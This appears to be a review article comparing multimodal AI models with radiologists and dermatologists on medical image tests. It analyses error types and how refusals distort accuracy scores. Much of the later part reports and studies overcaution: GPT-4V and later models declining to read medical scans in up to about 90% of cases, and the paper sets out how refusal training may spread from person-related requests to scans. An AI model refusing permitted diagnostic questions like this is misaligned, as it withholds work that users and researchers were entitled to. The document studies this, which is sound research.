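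On a set of cases chosen for their difficulty, four radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, o3 23%, Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%. On the MRI cases, radiologists scored 98% and GPT-5 45%, so the signs were clear enough for specialists. Scores on routine scans would probably be higher.

The trainees' overall score is uncertain. The paper also reports that they scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. These results would average 56% over the 50 cases, which is 11 points above the paper's overall figure, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

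Datta and colleagues also read the reasoning the models wrote before answering and sorted the errors into types. The examples below are all from GPT-5.

| Error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-detection | The model misses a visible finding | It missed a swelling where the tube from the left kidney enters the bladder |
| Over-detection | The model reports a finding that isn't there | In the same case, it reported cysts in two normal kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease |
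| Mislocalisation | The model puts a real finding in the wrong place | It noticed a cyst in the chest but not that it was inside the heart |
| Misinterpretation | The model describes a finding correctly but gives it the wrong meaning | It noticed a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder, when the joint at the collarbone's outer end had dislocated |
| Premature closure | The model stops at its first idea | It diagnosed a disease of the brainstem from one area and did not consider Joubert syndrome, the inherited condition that the patient had |
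| Contradiction | The conclusion conflicts with the findings | It described over-inflated lungs and then called the X-ray normal |

The first two rows are the omissions and hallucinated findings seen in earlier tests. The team also described four biases that can influence any of these errors, such as fixing on an early guess or favouring familiar diseases. They consider missed findings especially common but did not publish counts. A model's written reasoning may differ from the process that produced its answer, so the table is more reliable for identifying what went wrong than for explaining why.

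Later models have narrowed the gap. In November 2025 the same team published an update, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. On the same 50 cases, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% through Google's website and averaged 57% over three runs with a high reasoning setting. That is above the trainees' published 45%, but close to the 56% implied by their results for each type of scan. In one case that GPT-5 had mistaken for a different bowel problem, Gemini 3 Pro located the swollen appendix, ruled out similar conditions and correctly diagnosed appendicitis.

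The team's second version has 200 cases, and The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports results for 16 models. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, nearly level with the radiologists. The main score also considers confidence and deducts points for confident wrong answers. On this score, the radiologists got 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, got 758. The newest models get many hard cases right, but their confident mistakes still leave them well behind specialists.

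### Three tests from autumn 2026

Three tests show how more recent models handle images, although none used ultrasound or MRI. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Another AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, sorted the wrong answers by cause, and a second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

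The 73% partly reflects how the researchers built the test, because 58% of the questions include a picture and they kept only questions that at least one model got wrong. But the models did worst on visual questions, while people who tried the draft questions did best on the visual ones.

Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with others. Kelly and colleagues grouped similar questions in fours and measured how often a model got a whole group right on repeated tries. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

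*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), another test with non-medical pictures, found a similar imbalance. Of 8,573 failures by 24 models, 53% were errors of perception and only 5% were errors of logical reasoning. The rest involved inferring something that the picture didn't directly show. The most common single error, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue, the same kind of error as missing a subtle sign on a scan.

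Only one of the three tests used medical images. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Lynch (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 two images of each of 200 skin lesions, an ordinary close-up and one taken through a skin microscope. The models had to choose among six diagnoses. Biopsies had confirmed the diagnosis of every lesion.

The comparison model was Inception v3, an image-recognition network that Google published in 2015. Lynch fine-tuned it for about twenty minutes on 68,011 skin images, after removing the test lesions and all other images of the same patients. The table shows how many lesions each system diagnosed correctly.

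| Diagnosis | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis (a sun-damage patch that can become cancer) | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless warty growth) | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
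| All | 200 | 84 (42%) | 85 (42%) | 125 (62%) |

GPT-6 Astra found all 25 basal cell carcinomas, but only because it gave that diagnosis to 75 lesions, 14 of which were melanomas, a more dangerous cancer. Both language models labeled one thin melanoma on an ear a harmless growth and cleared the patient to go home. Inception v3 did better overall, but it also missed 17 of the 30 melanomas.

Every lesion had looked suspicious enough for a doctor to remove or sample it, so the test was harder than everyday practice. Inception v3 had an advantage because its training images came from the same public archive as the test images.

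### Which explanations have evidence?

A wrong diagnosis can come from misreading the image or from not knowing enough medicine. Several experiments point to misreading. GPT-4V did much better on exam questions when experts described the picture in words, and Schramm and colleagues saw a similar effect on brain MRI. More reasoning barely helped GPT-5 on Radiology's Last Exam, where it scored 25% with low effort and 26% with high effort, while its average reply time rose from 10 seconds to 66.

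Yan and colleagues tested this on open models by adding image descriptions written by GPT-4o, which raised accuracy by 9.4 points on average. But accuracy also rose by 6.5 points when the models wrote their own descriptions, so GPT-4o's better reading of the images explains only part of the gain.

Shrinking or summarising an image could destroy small signs. Suppose an ultrasound image shows a strip of the neck 40 millimetres wide across the 896 pixels that Gemma 3 uses. A bright speck of half a millimetre in a thyroid nodule would then be about 11 pixels wide. Each image token summarises an area of 56 × 56 pixels. If the speck lies entirely inside one such area, it takes up about 4% of it, and the summary may not preserve the speck.

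Shrinking images could plausibly make models miss subtle findings, but none of these teams tested this by showing a model the same scans at several sizes. Lost resolution can't be the only cause, because GPT-4V misplaced whole livers and kidneys. Shrinking is also unlikely to explain GPT-6 Astra's errors on skin, since by default that model keeps images at their original size up to a high limit.

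The boxes, the turned images and the position questions in ProbMed all show that models locate things badly, and there is some evidence that this causes wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues' chat model answered far more ultrasound questions correctly once a separate program outlined the structures for it. In Javan and colleagues' study, an arrow helped GPT-4V find a broken bone it had missed.

But marking the finding on the image isn't always enough. In one of the Shanghai team's CT cases, arrows pointed to a pouch in the wall of the small bowel, but GPT-4V reported a lesion in the left kidney. It had misjudged either where the arrows pointed or which organ was there.

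Datta and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 tended to diagnose pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung when the patient had a rarer chest condition. They suspect this is because common diseases dominate its training images, but they neither counted these errors nor tested the explanation. Favouring common diseases can also be a reasonable response to an unclear image. Suppose a common disease is 20 times as frequent as a rare one, and a particular sign is 200 times as likely in the rare one. A reader who recognises the sign should favour the rare disease by 10 to 1. If a model reads the image so poorly that what it detects is only 5 times as likely in the rare disease, it should still favour the common one by 4 to 1. GPT-5's tendency to choose common diseases could therefore result from poor image reading.

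Models overused certain answers in the skin test. Claude Fable 5.1 diagnosed actinic keratosis in 53 lesions when only 20 had it, and GPT-6 Astra overused basal cell carcinoma. Frequency in the population can't explain GPT-6 Astra's choice, because moles are far more common than basal cell carcinomas.

**Reliance on text** has the most direct experimental support. Buckley and colleagues changed GPT-4V's answers with misleading text, and Huppertz and colleagues found that it usually still diagnosed disease after they swapped in normal images. In one of the Shanghai team's cases, a man had an abnormal channel between his bladder and bowel. When the prompt described his symptoms and a history of bowel disease, GPT-4V reported gas in the bladder and a possible channel on his X-rays. Without that information, it described the same X-rays as if they were a routine check of the spine and hips, and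 found no sign of the disease.

Text printed on an image can have a similar effect. In two sets of ultrasound images showing clots in leg veins, GPT-4V focused on the labels and neglected the picture. Reliance on text mostly explains how a model can score well without reading the image, and why a misleading history can make it miss a sign. It can't explain the errors on Radiology's Last Exam, where the models received no patient history.

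**Training captions may name only obvious features.** A model trained on captioned images may learn little about signs that the captions rarely mention. If most captions just say "brain MRI with tumour", they don't teach the model what the tumour's edge looks like. The Shanghai team noted that even Radiopaedia's descriptions cover what interested the radiologist and often leave out the rest. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4V's training data, and none of these studies compared otherwise identical models trained on brief and detailed captions.

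There is better evidence that specialised training helps in general. CheXagent, a model trained only on chest X-rays, told normal from abnormal in 77% of ProbMed's chest X-rays, against 53% for GPT-4V, but it was much worse than GPT-4V at naming the type of scan or the organ. Inception v3's lead on skin lesions also fits, since it learned from tens of thousands of skin images. But the specialised systems also differ from the general ones in design, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gap comes from captions.

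## How often did GPT-4V decline to answer, and what did that do to its scores?

GPT-4V declined no questions in one test with medical images and about 90% in another. Some research teams left refusals out of the score, while others counted them as wrong answers. That choice alone could change a score by 20 points or change which model ranked first.

### Retired questions from a radiology exam

Hayden, Klochko and colleagues at Henry Ford Health in Detroit encountered refusals when they tested GPT-4V on retired questions from the American College of Radiology's in-training exam, which residency programmes use to check trainees' progress. They ran the tests between September 2023 and March 2024, and that September the journal *Radiology* published their study, *Performance of GPT-4 with Vision on Text- and Image-based ACR Diagnostic Radiology*.

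GPT-4V got 246 of the main test's 377 questions right (65.3%). It got 159 of the 195 text-only questions right (81.5%), but only 87 of the 182 questions with an image (47.8%). Weak image reading probably explains much of this gap, though the image questions may also have been harder in other ways.

RSNA's *Vision-based ChatGPT Shows Deficits Interpreting Radiologic Images* (2024), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, reports that GPT-4V did best on chest images (69%) and worst on nuclear medicine images (2 of 10). It sometimes chose the correct answer despite misreading the image. In one such case, it missed an obvious lesion in the left adrenal gland and described a liver lesion that did not exist.

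The team also compared five prompts:

- The original prompt told the model that it was taking a radiology board exam and should choose the correct answers.
- The basic prompt asked for the single best answer to a retired board exam question.
- The short instruction asked for the answer letter without any reasoning.
- The long instruction gave the model the role of a board-certified radiologist and told it to evaluate each question and image carefully.
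- The chain-of-thought prompt asked it to think step by step.

On text-only questions, the chain-of-thought prompt scored 6.1 percentage points higher than the long instruction, 6.8 higher than the basic prompt and 8.9 higher than the original prompt. The 6.1-point difference was no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. On image questions, the team found no significant differences between prompts.

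With the basic prompt, GPT-4V declined to answer 120 questions, most of which included an image. According to RSNA, it got 183 of 265 questions right, or 69%, not counting the refusals.

These totals don't match the main test, since 265 and 120 add up to 385, eight more than the 377 unique questions. The 265 can't include the 120 refusals, because the refusals and the 183 right answers add up to 303. The team probably compared the prompts on its original 386 questions, before removing nine duplicates, though that leaves one question unaccounted for. If refusals count as wrong, GPT-4V got between 47% and 49% right, whichever total is correct.

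The 69% is no evidence that the basic prompt made GPT-4V more accurate than in the main test, where it scored 65.3%. The model had mostly declined image questions, so a larger share of the remaining ones were text-only, which it answered more accurately. With the same accuracy on each kind of question as in the main test, it would have got about 73% of the remaining questions right if all 120 declined questions had an image, and about 65% if only slightly more than half did. The observed 69% is within that range.

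Whether refusals count as wrong answers also affects which prompt ranks last. RSNA reports that the short instruction was the least accurate, at 62.6%, which makes sense only if the basic prompt's refusals are excluded. If they were counted as wrong, the basic prompt would have come last, unless the short instruction also produced many refusals. RSNA gives a refusal count only for the basic prompt.

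### Three ways to score a refusal

Researchers can leave refusals out, count them as wrong, or report coverage (the share of questions answered) next to accuracy on answered questions.

Leaving out refusals has little effect on accuracy when they are rare. Brin and colleagues omitted the 14 of 230 emergency images for which GPT-4V gave no answer about disease, and counting those as wrong would lower its accuracy only from 35% to 33%. When refusals are common, the score depends on which questions the model skipped. *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics* (Kaczmarczyk, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4V tended to skip slightly harder questions in the NEJM Image Challenge. Human participants averaged 50.0% on the questions it answered and 47.6% on those it declined.

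Counting refusals as wrong stops a model from raising its score by skipping hard questions, but it can push a score below chance. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on five-option questions without their images because it usually declined to choose. The same rule can exaggerate how much images help. When the text only asked for a diagnosis, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision often refused to answer without the image, and Buckley and colleagues marked those replies wrong. Guessing would have got about a fifth of them right. The 15-point gap between its scores with and without images therefore partly reflects refusals.

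Accuracy on all questions equals coverage (the share of questions answered) multiplied by accuracy on answered questions. Reporting coverage separately therefore shows how much of a low score comes from unanswered questions and how much from wrong answers. *Do LLMs Have 'the Eye' for MRI?* tested whether GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini could name the MRI sequence and detect disease in 35,711 brain MRI slices from 500 patients. GPT-4o never gave a usable answer for 10,006 slices (28%), while the other two models answered for every slice.

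| | GPT-4o | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Sequence correct, answered slices | 86% | 66% | 46% |
| Sequence correct, all slices | 62% | 66% | 46% |
| Normal or abnormal correct, answered slices | 74% | 66% | 75% |
| Normal or abnormal correct, all slices | 54% | 66% | 75% |

GPT-4o was clearly the best at naming sequences on the slices it answered, but it fell behind Grok when refusals counted as wrong. It would have had to answer about 77% of the slices to match Grok. On the disease question, it was level with Gemini by one measure and last by the other. None of the disease scores is good, because about 80% of the slices were normal and a model that always answered "normal" would have beaten all three.

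Comparing the models on the slices each one answered is still not quite fair, because Grok and Gemini were also scored on the slices that GPT-4o skipped. The team therefore compared all three on only the slices that GPT-4o had answered. The AUROC for detecting disease, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.61 for Gemini and 0.58 for both Grok and GPT-4o. The team also counted GPT-4o's refusals as "abnormal", then as "normal", then as halfway between. Gemini scored highest each time. GPT-4o scored lowest when its refusals counted as "abnormal", and did not differ significantly from Grok in the other two cases.

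Refusals can also make a model look better at recognising healthy patients. When the Ankara team grouped slices by sequence, it counted a sequence as abnormal if the model flagged any slice in it. GPT-4o did best on the normal sequences, but the team pointed out that each slice it refused to assess was one fewer chance of a false alarm.

A similar effect may explain why GPT-4V scored differently in two tests on nearly the same Image Challenge questions. In the test by Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, GPT-4V answered 718 of 945 questions (76%), and the rest counted as wrong. Anthropic's three Claude 3 models answered every question and scored 59% to 60%, ahead of GPT-4V. To match the best of them, GPT-4V would have needed to get 79% of its answered questions right. Buckley and colleagues apparently used the same version of GPT-4V and also counted refusals as wrong, apart from three questions that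 they dropped. It scored 63% in their test, which would have put it ahead of all three Claude models. Fewer refusals in that test would explain the higher score, though the two teams also used different prompts.

### When a better prompt only means fewer refusals

Some reported gains in accuracy come from the model answering more questions, rather than from its answers being right more often. Noda, Ueno and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of GPT-4V in Answering the Japanese Otolaryngology Board Certification Examination Questions*, tested GPT-4V on the 100 questions of Japan's 2023 exam for ear, nose and throat specialists, 46 of which had images. They entered each question in Japanese and in English translation, with and without added instructions, and ran each version three times. The first two columns of results below are their averages, and the last column is calculated from them.

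| Input | Declined | Correct, all questions | Correct, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 46% | 25% | 46% |
| Japanese with instructions | 22% | 37% | 47% |
| English | 28% | 31% | 43% |
| English with instructions | 3% | 47% | 49% |

With translation and instructions, the score on all questions nearly doubled, mostly because GPT-4V declined fewer questions. Accuracy on answered questions barely changed. Noda and colleagues concluded that translation and instructions improved accuracy, and there may be a small real improvement that the last column doesn't show, because GPT-4V answered more of the harder image questions in the versions with fewer refusals. On text-only questions, accuracy on answered questions rose from 47% to 53% between the first version and the last.

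Refusals can also hide a difference between models. In Yudovich, Mainer and colleagues (2026), *An Exploratory Study*, one investigator graded four chatbots' interpretations of 16 urology images on a scale from 1 to 5. Microsoft's Copilot refused four images, three of them ultrasound, and Google's Gemini refused all 16. On the 12 images that ChatGPT-4o, Grok and Copilot all interpreted, with an arrow marking the abnormality, the three did not differ significantly (P = 0.15). When the team included all 16 images and gave each refusal the lowest grade, the three differed significantly (P = 0.007). Gemini has no accuracy on answered questions because it answered none, so only its coverage, which was zero, describes what a user would have got.

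### Refusal counts across studies

The table gives refusal counts for GPT-4V and GPT-4o. It includes one study of microscope slides, *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology*, because its researchers counted refusals with and without clinical information about the patient. "API" means the programming interface for developers, not the ChatGPT web page.

| Study and model | Task | What the model received | Access and date | Declined |
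|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huppertz and colleagues, GPT-4V | Diagnose 206 scans | Image only | Chat page, October 2023 to January 2024 | 89 (43%) |
| Same | Same scans | Image, age, sex and main complaint | Same | 27 (13%) |
| Brin and colleagues, GPT-4V | Name the disease in 230 emergency images | Image and a fixed answer form | API, by November 2023 | 14 (6%) |
| Noda and colleagues, GPT-4V | 46 image questions from a specialist exam | Question in Japanese | Entered by hand, by March 2024 | 90% |
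| Same | Same questions | English translation with instructions | Same | 6% |
| Hayden and colleagues, GPT-4V | About 385 exam questions, half with images | Basic prompt | September 2023 to March 2024 | 120 (31%) |
| Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, GPT-4V | 945 NEJM questions | Image, text and five options | API, December 2023 or later | 227 (24%) |
| *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology*, GPT-4V | 52 multiple-choice questions | Image and question | API, February 2024 | 24 (46%) |
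| Same | Same questions | Clinical information added | Same | 5 (10%) |
| Sussan and colleagues, GPT-4V | 29 neuroradiology cases | History, images and four options | July 2024 | 0 |
| *Do LLMs Have ‘the Eye’ for MRI?*, GPT-4o | 35,711 brain MRI slices | One slice and a fixed answer form | API, November to December 2024 | 10,006 (28%) |
| Yudovich and colleagues, GPT-4o | 16 urology images | Image only | Chat page, May 2025 | 0 |

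The counts are not strictly comparable, partly because some teams accepted the first reply and others asked again. Huppertz and colleagues counted initial refusals, before they sent follow-up messages. The pathology and Ankara teams counted a refusal only after three failed attempts, so their figures understate how often a user would be refused on the first try. The Ankara team sent 71,542 requests for its 35,711 slices, about two per slice.

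### Refusals, hedges and disclaimers

Teams also defined refusal differently. Huppertz and colleagues distinguished refusals from hedged answers, with a separate follow-up message for long lists of possible diagnoses.

Other teams counted refusals together with wrong answers. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal ChatGPT for Medical Applications*, tested GPT-4V on 133 questions through the chat page and scored both refusals and ambiguous answers as wrong. (A different team built ProbMed.) One question asked whether an image showed atrophy, or shrinkage, of the brain. GPT-4V said that it was not a pathologist, then answered that there might be differences suggesting "potential volume changes". The team marked this as wrong because a change in volume could mean growth or shrinkage. It would have accepted "It appears to be atrophy", which is cautious but clear.

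On closed-ended questions about pathology images, GPT-4V scored 35.3% in this test, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Refusals and vague replies probably account for part of the shortfall, since a random guess always gives a definite answer, but the scores don't show how much.

Some vague replies were also reasonable. When Yan, Zhang and colleagues asked about the size of an organ on a single CT image, GPT-4V often replied that it would need several slices to judge. A radiologist might say the same, but under the rule this reply counts like a wrong answer.

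Three other studies also mixed different kinds of missing answer:

- Brin and colleagues excluded replies of "unknown" together with outright refusals.
- The Ankara team recorded any slice without a correctly formatted answer after three tries as "not answered". GPT-4o's reasons ranged from ethical objections to admitting that it could not decide, and they changed from one attempt to the next on the same slice.
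- In *A Multimodal Large Language Model as an End-to-End Classifier of Thyroid Nodule*, 802 of 6,912 replies were invalid. Most of these said that the model could not view the image, but others gave a letter where the task required a number. OpenAI's o3 had the fewest invalid replies (1.4%), against 25% for LLaVA-Med.

Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, gave three models dental X-rays and a form with a field for "unable to determine". GPT-5.4 used the field in 227 of 8,460 replies (2.7%), which the team recorded as refusals and left out of its main analyses. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used it. Using a field the form provides is following instructions, so the 2.7% measures something different from GPT-4V's refusals in a free-text chat.

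### What the refusal rate depends on

GPT-4V declined to answer far more often when a question included an image. In Noda and colleagues' Japanese version without instructions, it declined 11% of text-only questions and 90% of image questions.

GPT-4V refused less often when it was given clinical information about the patient. The refusal rate fell from 46% to 10% in the pathology study and from 43% to 13% in the study by Huppertz and colleagues. GPT-4V was also more likely to answer NEJM questions that had longer texts. Image-only tests best isolate how well the model reads images, but they also tend to produce the most refusals.

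Huppertz and colleagues give 89 as both the number of refusals without clinical information and the number of images that needed one follow-up. They also give 27 as both the number of refusals with clinical information and the number of images that needed two follow-ups. This could be a coincidence, but either the refusal counts or the follow-up counts may be wrong. The total of 116 refusals in 412 readings fits their percentages for each type of scan.

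Those percentages differ modestly, at 35% for X-rays, 29% for images of blood vessels, 27% for CT and 23% for MRI. That study didn't include ultrasound, but Brin and colleagues' counts imply that GPT-4V gave no answer about disease for 8 of 74 ultrasound images (11%), 4 of 103 CT images and 2 of 53 X-rays. These numbers are too small to show that it refused ultrasound more often, and some of the missing answers were "unknown". On the NEJM questions, GPT-4V was less likely to answer when the image was large.

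The content of the image also mattered a little. GPT-4o answered 75% of the abnormal MRI slices and 71% of the normal ones. It sometimes answered a slice on the second or third attempt after refusing it on the first, so a single refusal count, like a single accuracy score, depends partly on chance.

It is unclear whether using the API instead of the chat page changed how often the models refused. Refusals were common through both, and no team in the table put the same questions to a model both ways. GPT-4o refused 28% of slices through the API in late 2024 and none of 16 images on the chat page in May 2025, but the images, prompts and dates all differed.

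The evidence on when refusals began is also weak. Hayden and colleagues had not seen refusals when they first explored GPT-4V, and AuntMinnie's news report on their study, *GPT-4V is limited in interpreting radiologic images*, quotes them as saying the change suggests "an internal tightening of the model's safeguards". But *Can GPT-4V(ision) Serve Medical Applications?* had already described GPT-4V withholding diagnoses in October 2023, within weeks of its release. The test in which Hayden and colleagues reported refusals also used different prompts from their first exploration, so the new wording could have caused the refusals without any change to the model.

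## Why did GPT-4V decline, and do newer models still do so?

The most likely reason GPT-4V declined to read scans is that training on other sensitive requests also made it cautious about medical images. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this, and the company's description of the refusals it trained does not mention scans. Most newer models almost never refuse medical questions in text, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused between 12% and 99% of them, depending on the test. On images, newer models' refusal rates range from 0% to 41%.

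### What the system card says about medicine

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4V, which describes the model's risks and safety measures, lists medical advice as one of six risk areas that outside experts tested. Testers with medical training asked questions as a patient might and as a doctor might. GPT-4V sometimes answered a question about a medical image correctly and then got the same question wrong. It also made the left-right errors mentioned earlier, which OpenAI calls very dangerous in a diagnosis. Because of these problems, OpenAI judged the model unfit for any medical function.

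That verdict is about how people should use the model. The card separately describes what OpenAI trained the model to refuse. For pictures of people, OpenAI trained GPT-4V to decline questions about who someone is, questions about sensitive traits such as age and race, and requests for ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions that the image and text do not support, such as what job a woman in a photo has. OpenAI also trained it to refuse help with illicit behaviour. Medical images are not on the list, and the card describes no test of how often the model refused them.

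Before the release, more than a thousand developers tried GPT-4V over three months. OpenAI studied samples of their requests from July and August 2023, partly to see how they used it for medical advice, and found requests for diagnoses and treatment recommendations. OpenAI paid particular attention to attempts to infer people's health from pictures, and says the data helped it refine its models. It does not say what it changed, so it may have trained GPT-4V to be somewhat cautious about health without mentioning this in the card.

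### How refusal training can spread to scans

Besides rewarding the replies that human trainers preferred, OpenAI trained GPT-4V on examples of requests it should refuse. For illicit behaviour, the company had GPT-4 pick the two most harmful phrases in each of a set of harmful text requests, then replaced those phrases with pictures from the web. For example, a question about killing people now included a picture of a knife. For ungrounded inferences, OpenAI used prompts that testers had collected, such as a photo of a person with the question "What is this person's personality type?" OpenAI wanted the model to reply, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."

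OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse requests for illicit advice and ungrounded inferences. In OpenAI's tests, the trained model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and all requests for ungrounded inferences.

Each of these examples changes numerical weights that the model also uses for other requests, so it becomes more likely to refuse anything it represents in a similar way. If nearly all the training examples that show a person and ask for a conclusion about that person end in a refusal, the model may learn to decline conclusions about people in pictures. It may then also refuse a brain scan with the question "What is the diagnosis?" because that request is similar.

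A simplified calculation shows how this could produce the refusals that researchers saw. Suppose the chance of a refusal is 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s is a score that depends on the request. An ordinary question about a picture scores −4, so the model refuses it about 2% of the time. Training adds 3 points for a picture of a person and 4 for a request to draw a conclusion about that person. The personality question then scores 3, so the model refuses it about 95% of the time.

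The numbers in this example are invented so that the refusal rates resemble those Huppertz and colleagues measured, which were 43% with the image alone and 13% with clinical information. If a scan half resembles a photo of a person, and a diagnosis half resembles a guess about personality, the scan question gains 1.5 + 2 points. Its score is then −0.5, and the model refuses it 38% of the time, although no training example contained a scan. If the patient's age and complaint make the request look more like an ordinary clinical question and take off 1.5 points, the refusal rate drops to 12%.

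Trainers' ratings can also teach a model to decline, even without any examples of refusals. Suppose their preferences amount to 1 point for a right diagnosis, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for a polite refusal. A model that is right with probability p scores p − 3(1 − p) on average by answering, which is above zero only if p is more than 75%. GPT-4V was right far less often than that on most scans, so it would have learned to decline. OpenAI has not published its trainers' instructions, so outsiders don't know whether they penalised wrong medical answers this heavily.

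Developers can limit the spread of refusals by also rewarding the model during training for answering harmless requests that look like the forbidden ones. The system card mentions no such examples with medical images. It does describe GPT-4V's refusals about people as "fairly broad but imperfect".

Some requests may never have reached the model. OpenAI ran software that read any text in an uploaded image and scored it for harmful content, and it also screened uploads for explicit pictures. This screening may have blocked the two exam questions that Hirano and colleagues had to drop. Such a block differs from a reply in which the chatbot explains that it is not a doctor.

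### Policy, training or a change in the service?

GPT-4V refused scans inconsistently, which suggests that OpenAI did not deliberately train it to refuse them. OpenAI got the model to refuse to identify people more than 98% of the time, but its refusal rate on medical images ranged from zero to about 90% across studies. Adding a line about the patient could cut that rate by two-thirds, whereas a deliberate ban on diagnosis should hold whether or not the user gives details such as the patient's age.

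A milder policy is harder to rule out. OpenAI may have asked its trainers to prefer caution on medical questions, which would produce refusals much like those that had spread by accident.

Over-generalised training fits the details better than a ban does. It explains why GPT-4V declined image questions far more often than text questions on the same Japanese exam, and why added instructions and clinical details mattered so much. It explains the wording of the refusals less well. OpenAI wanted short refusals without an explanation, but GPT-4V usually told researchers that it was not a medical professional. That suggests a separate influence, perhaps training on medical advice in text. This evidence is weak, though, because even after training, only half of the model's refusals of ungrounded inferences were short in this way.

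Hayden, Klochko and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had tightened the model's safeguards over time. But the abstract of *Performance of GPT-4 with Vision on Text- and Image-based ACR Diagnostic Radiology* names only the September 2023 release as the model tested, so it gives no sign that they knowingly compared versions. The wording of the prompts may also have mattered. According to RSNA, the basic prompt led to 120 refusals and, unlike the long instruction, did not warn the model that failing to choose an answer would count as incorrect.

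Some later accounts present this suspicion as fact. *Vision-Based GPT-4 for Radiology Examinations*, a trade summary of the study, says GPT-4V declined questions "due to built-in safety protocols". Testing the idea would have required giving GPT-4V the same questions with the same prompt on different dates, which is no longer possible.

Some refusals may also have been correct, because a single image often isn't enough for a diagnosis. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) offers a way to identify these refusals. It sorts models' replies to questions that can't be answered from the image into attempted answers and three kinds of refusal, one of which is for refusals based on the missing evidence. A separate label marks replies that both refuse and attempt an answer. The study also tracks how individual replies change with the instructions, because a new instruction can turn some answers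 into refusals and some refusals into answers while the total number of refusals barely changes. The GPT-4V studies mostly reported only totals, so the share of reasonable refusals is unknown.

### Disclaimers have become rarer, which is a different change

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models warn users that they are not doctors. It did not count refusals, and a model can give a disclaimer and still answer, so the results cannot show whether models became more willing to read scans.

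The researchers used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, but no ultrasound or MRI images. They wrote prompts as a patient would, for example "What does my mammogram mean?", and sent each image to each model three times through the API between February and April 2025. They counted a reply as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor did not count.

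The table shows the share of replies with a disclaimer for each model whose results the paper gives in full. The years are the models' release years. OpenAI had already withdrawn the preview version of GPT-4V, so GPT-4 Turbo is the most closely related model in the test.

| Year | Company and model | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo | 34% | 26.3% | 11.8% |
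| 2023 | xAI, Grok Beta | 22.2% | 22.2% | 3.3% |
| 2024 | Google, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.2% | 54.1% | 33.8% |
| 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2025 | xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.9% | 68.8% | 26.0% |

Disclaimers fell most steeply in OpenAI's models. On mammograms, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o gave them in 11.7% of replies, the August version in 1.7% and the November version in none. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024, gave them in 15% to 24% of replies. Google's models gave far more disclaimers than the others, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave more of them on chest X-rays than its predecessor had.

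Sharma and colleagues report that the average disclaimer rate for images fell from 19.6% for the 2023 models to 1.05% for the 2025 models. The plain average of the six percentages in the table is 20.0% for 2023, close to the published figure, but 10.4% for 2025, about ten times the published figure. A misplaced decimal point would account for the difference, which Sharma and colleagues don't explain. By the table's percentages, disclaimers on images fell by about half overall and almost disappeared from every company's models except Google's.

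On 500 text-based medical questions, the average fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2025 figure matches the individual results. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Models gave more disclaimers when an image showed something serious. GPT-4 Turbo included one in 52% of its replies to the mammograms most suspicious for cancer. Models that diagnosed images more accurately also gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Accuracy may not have caused the drop in disclaimers, because newer models tend to be more accurate and a company may drop disclaimers for other reasons.

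Other studies found much higher rates, partly because they asked different questions and counted different things:

- In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, a study of hip X-rays, GPT-4o gave a disclaimer in 96.9% of replies, Gemini in 76.8% and Claude in 60.0%. One typical disclaimer told the user that the child's medical team must review the X-ray.
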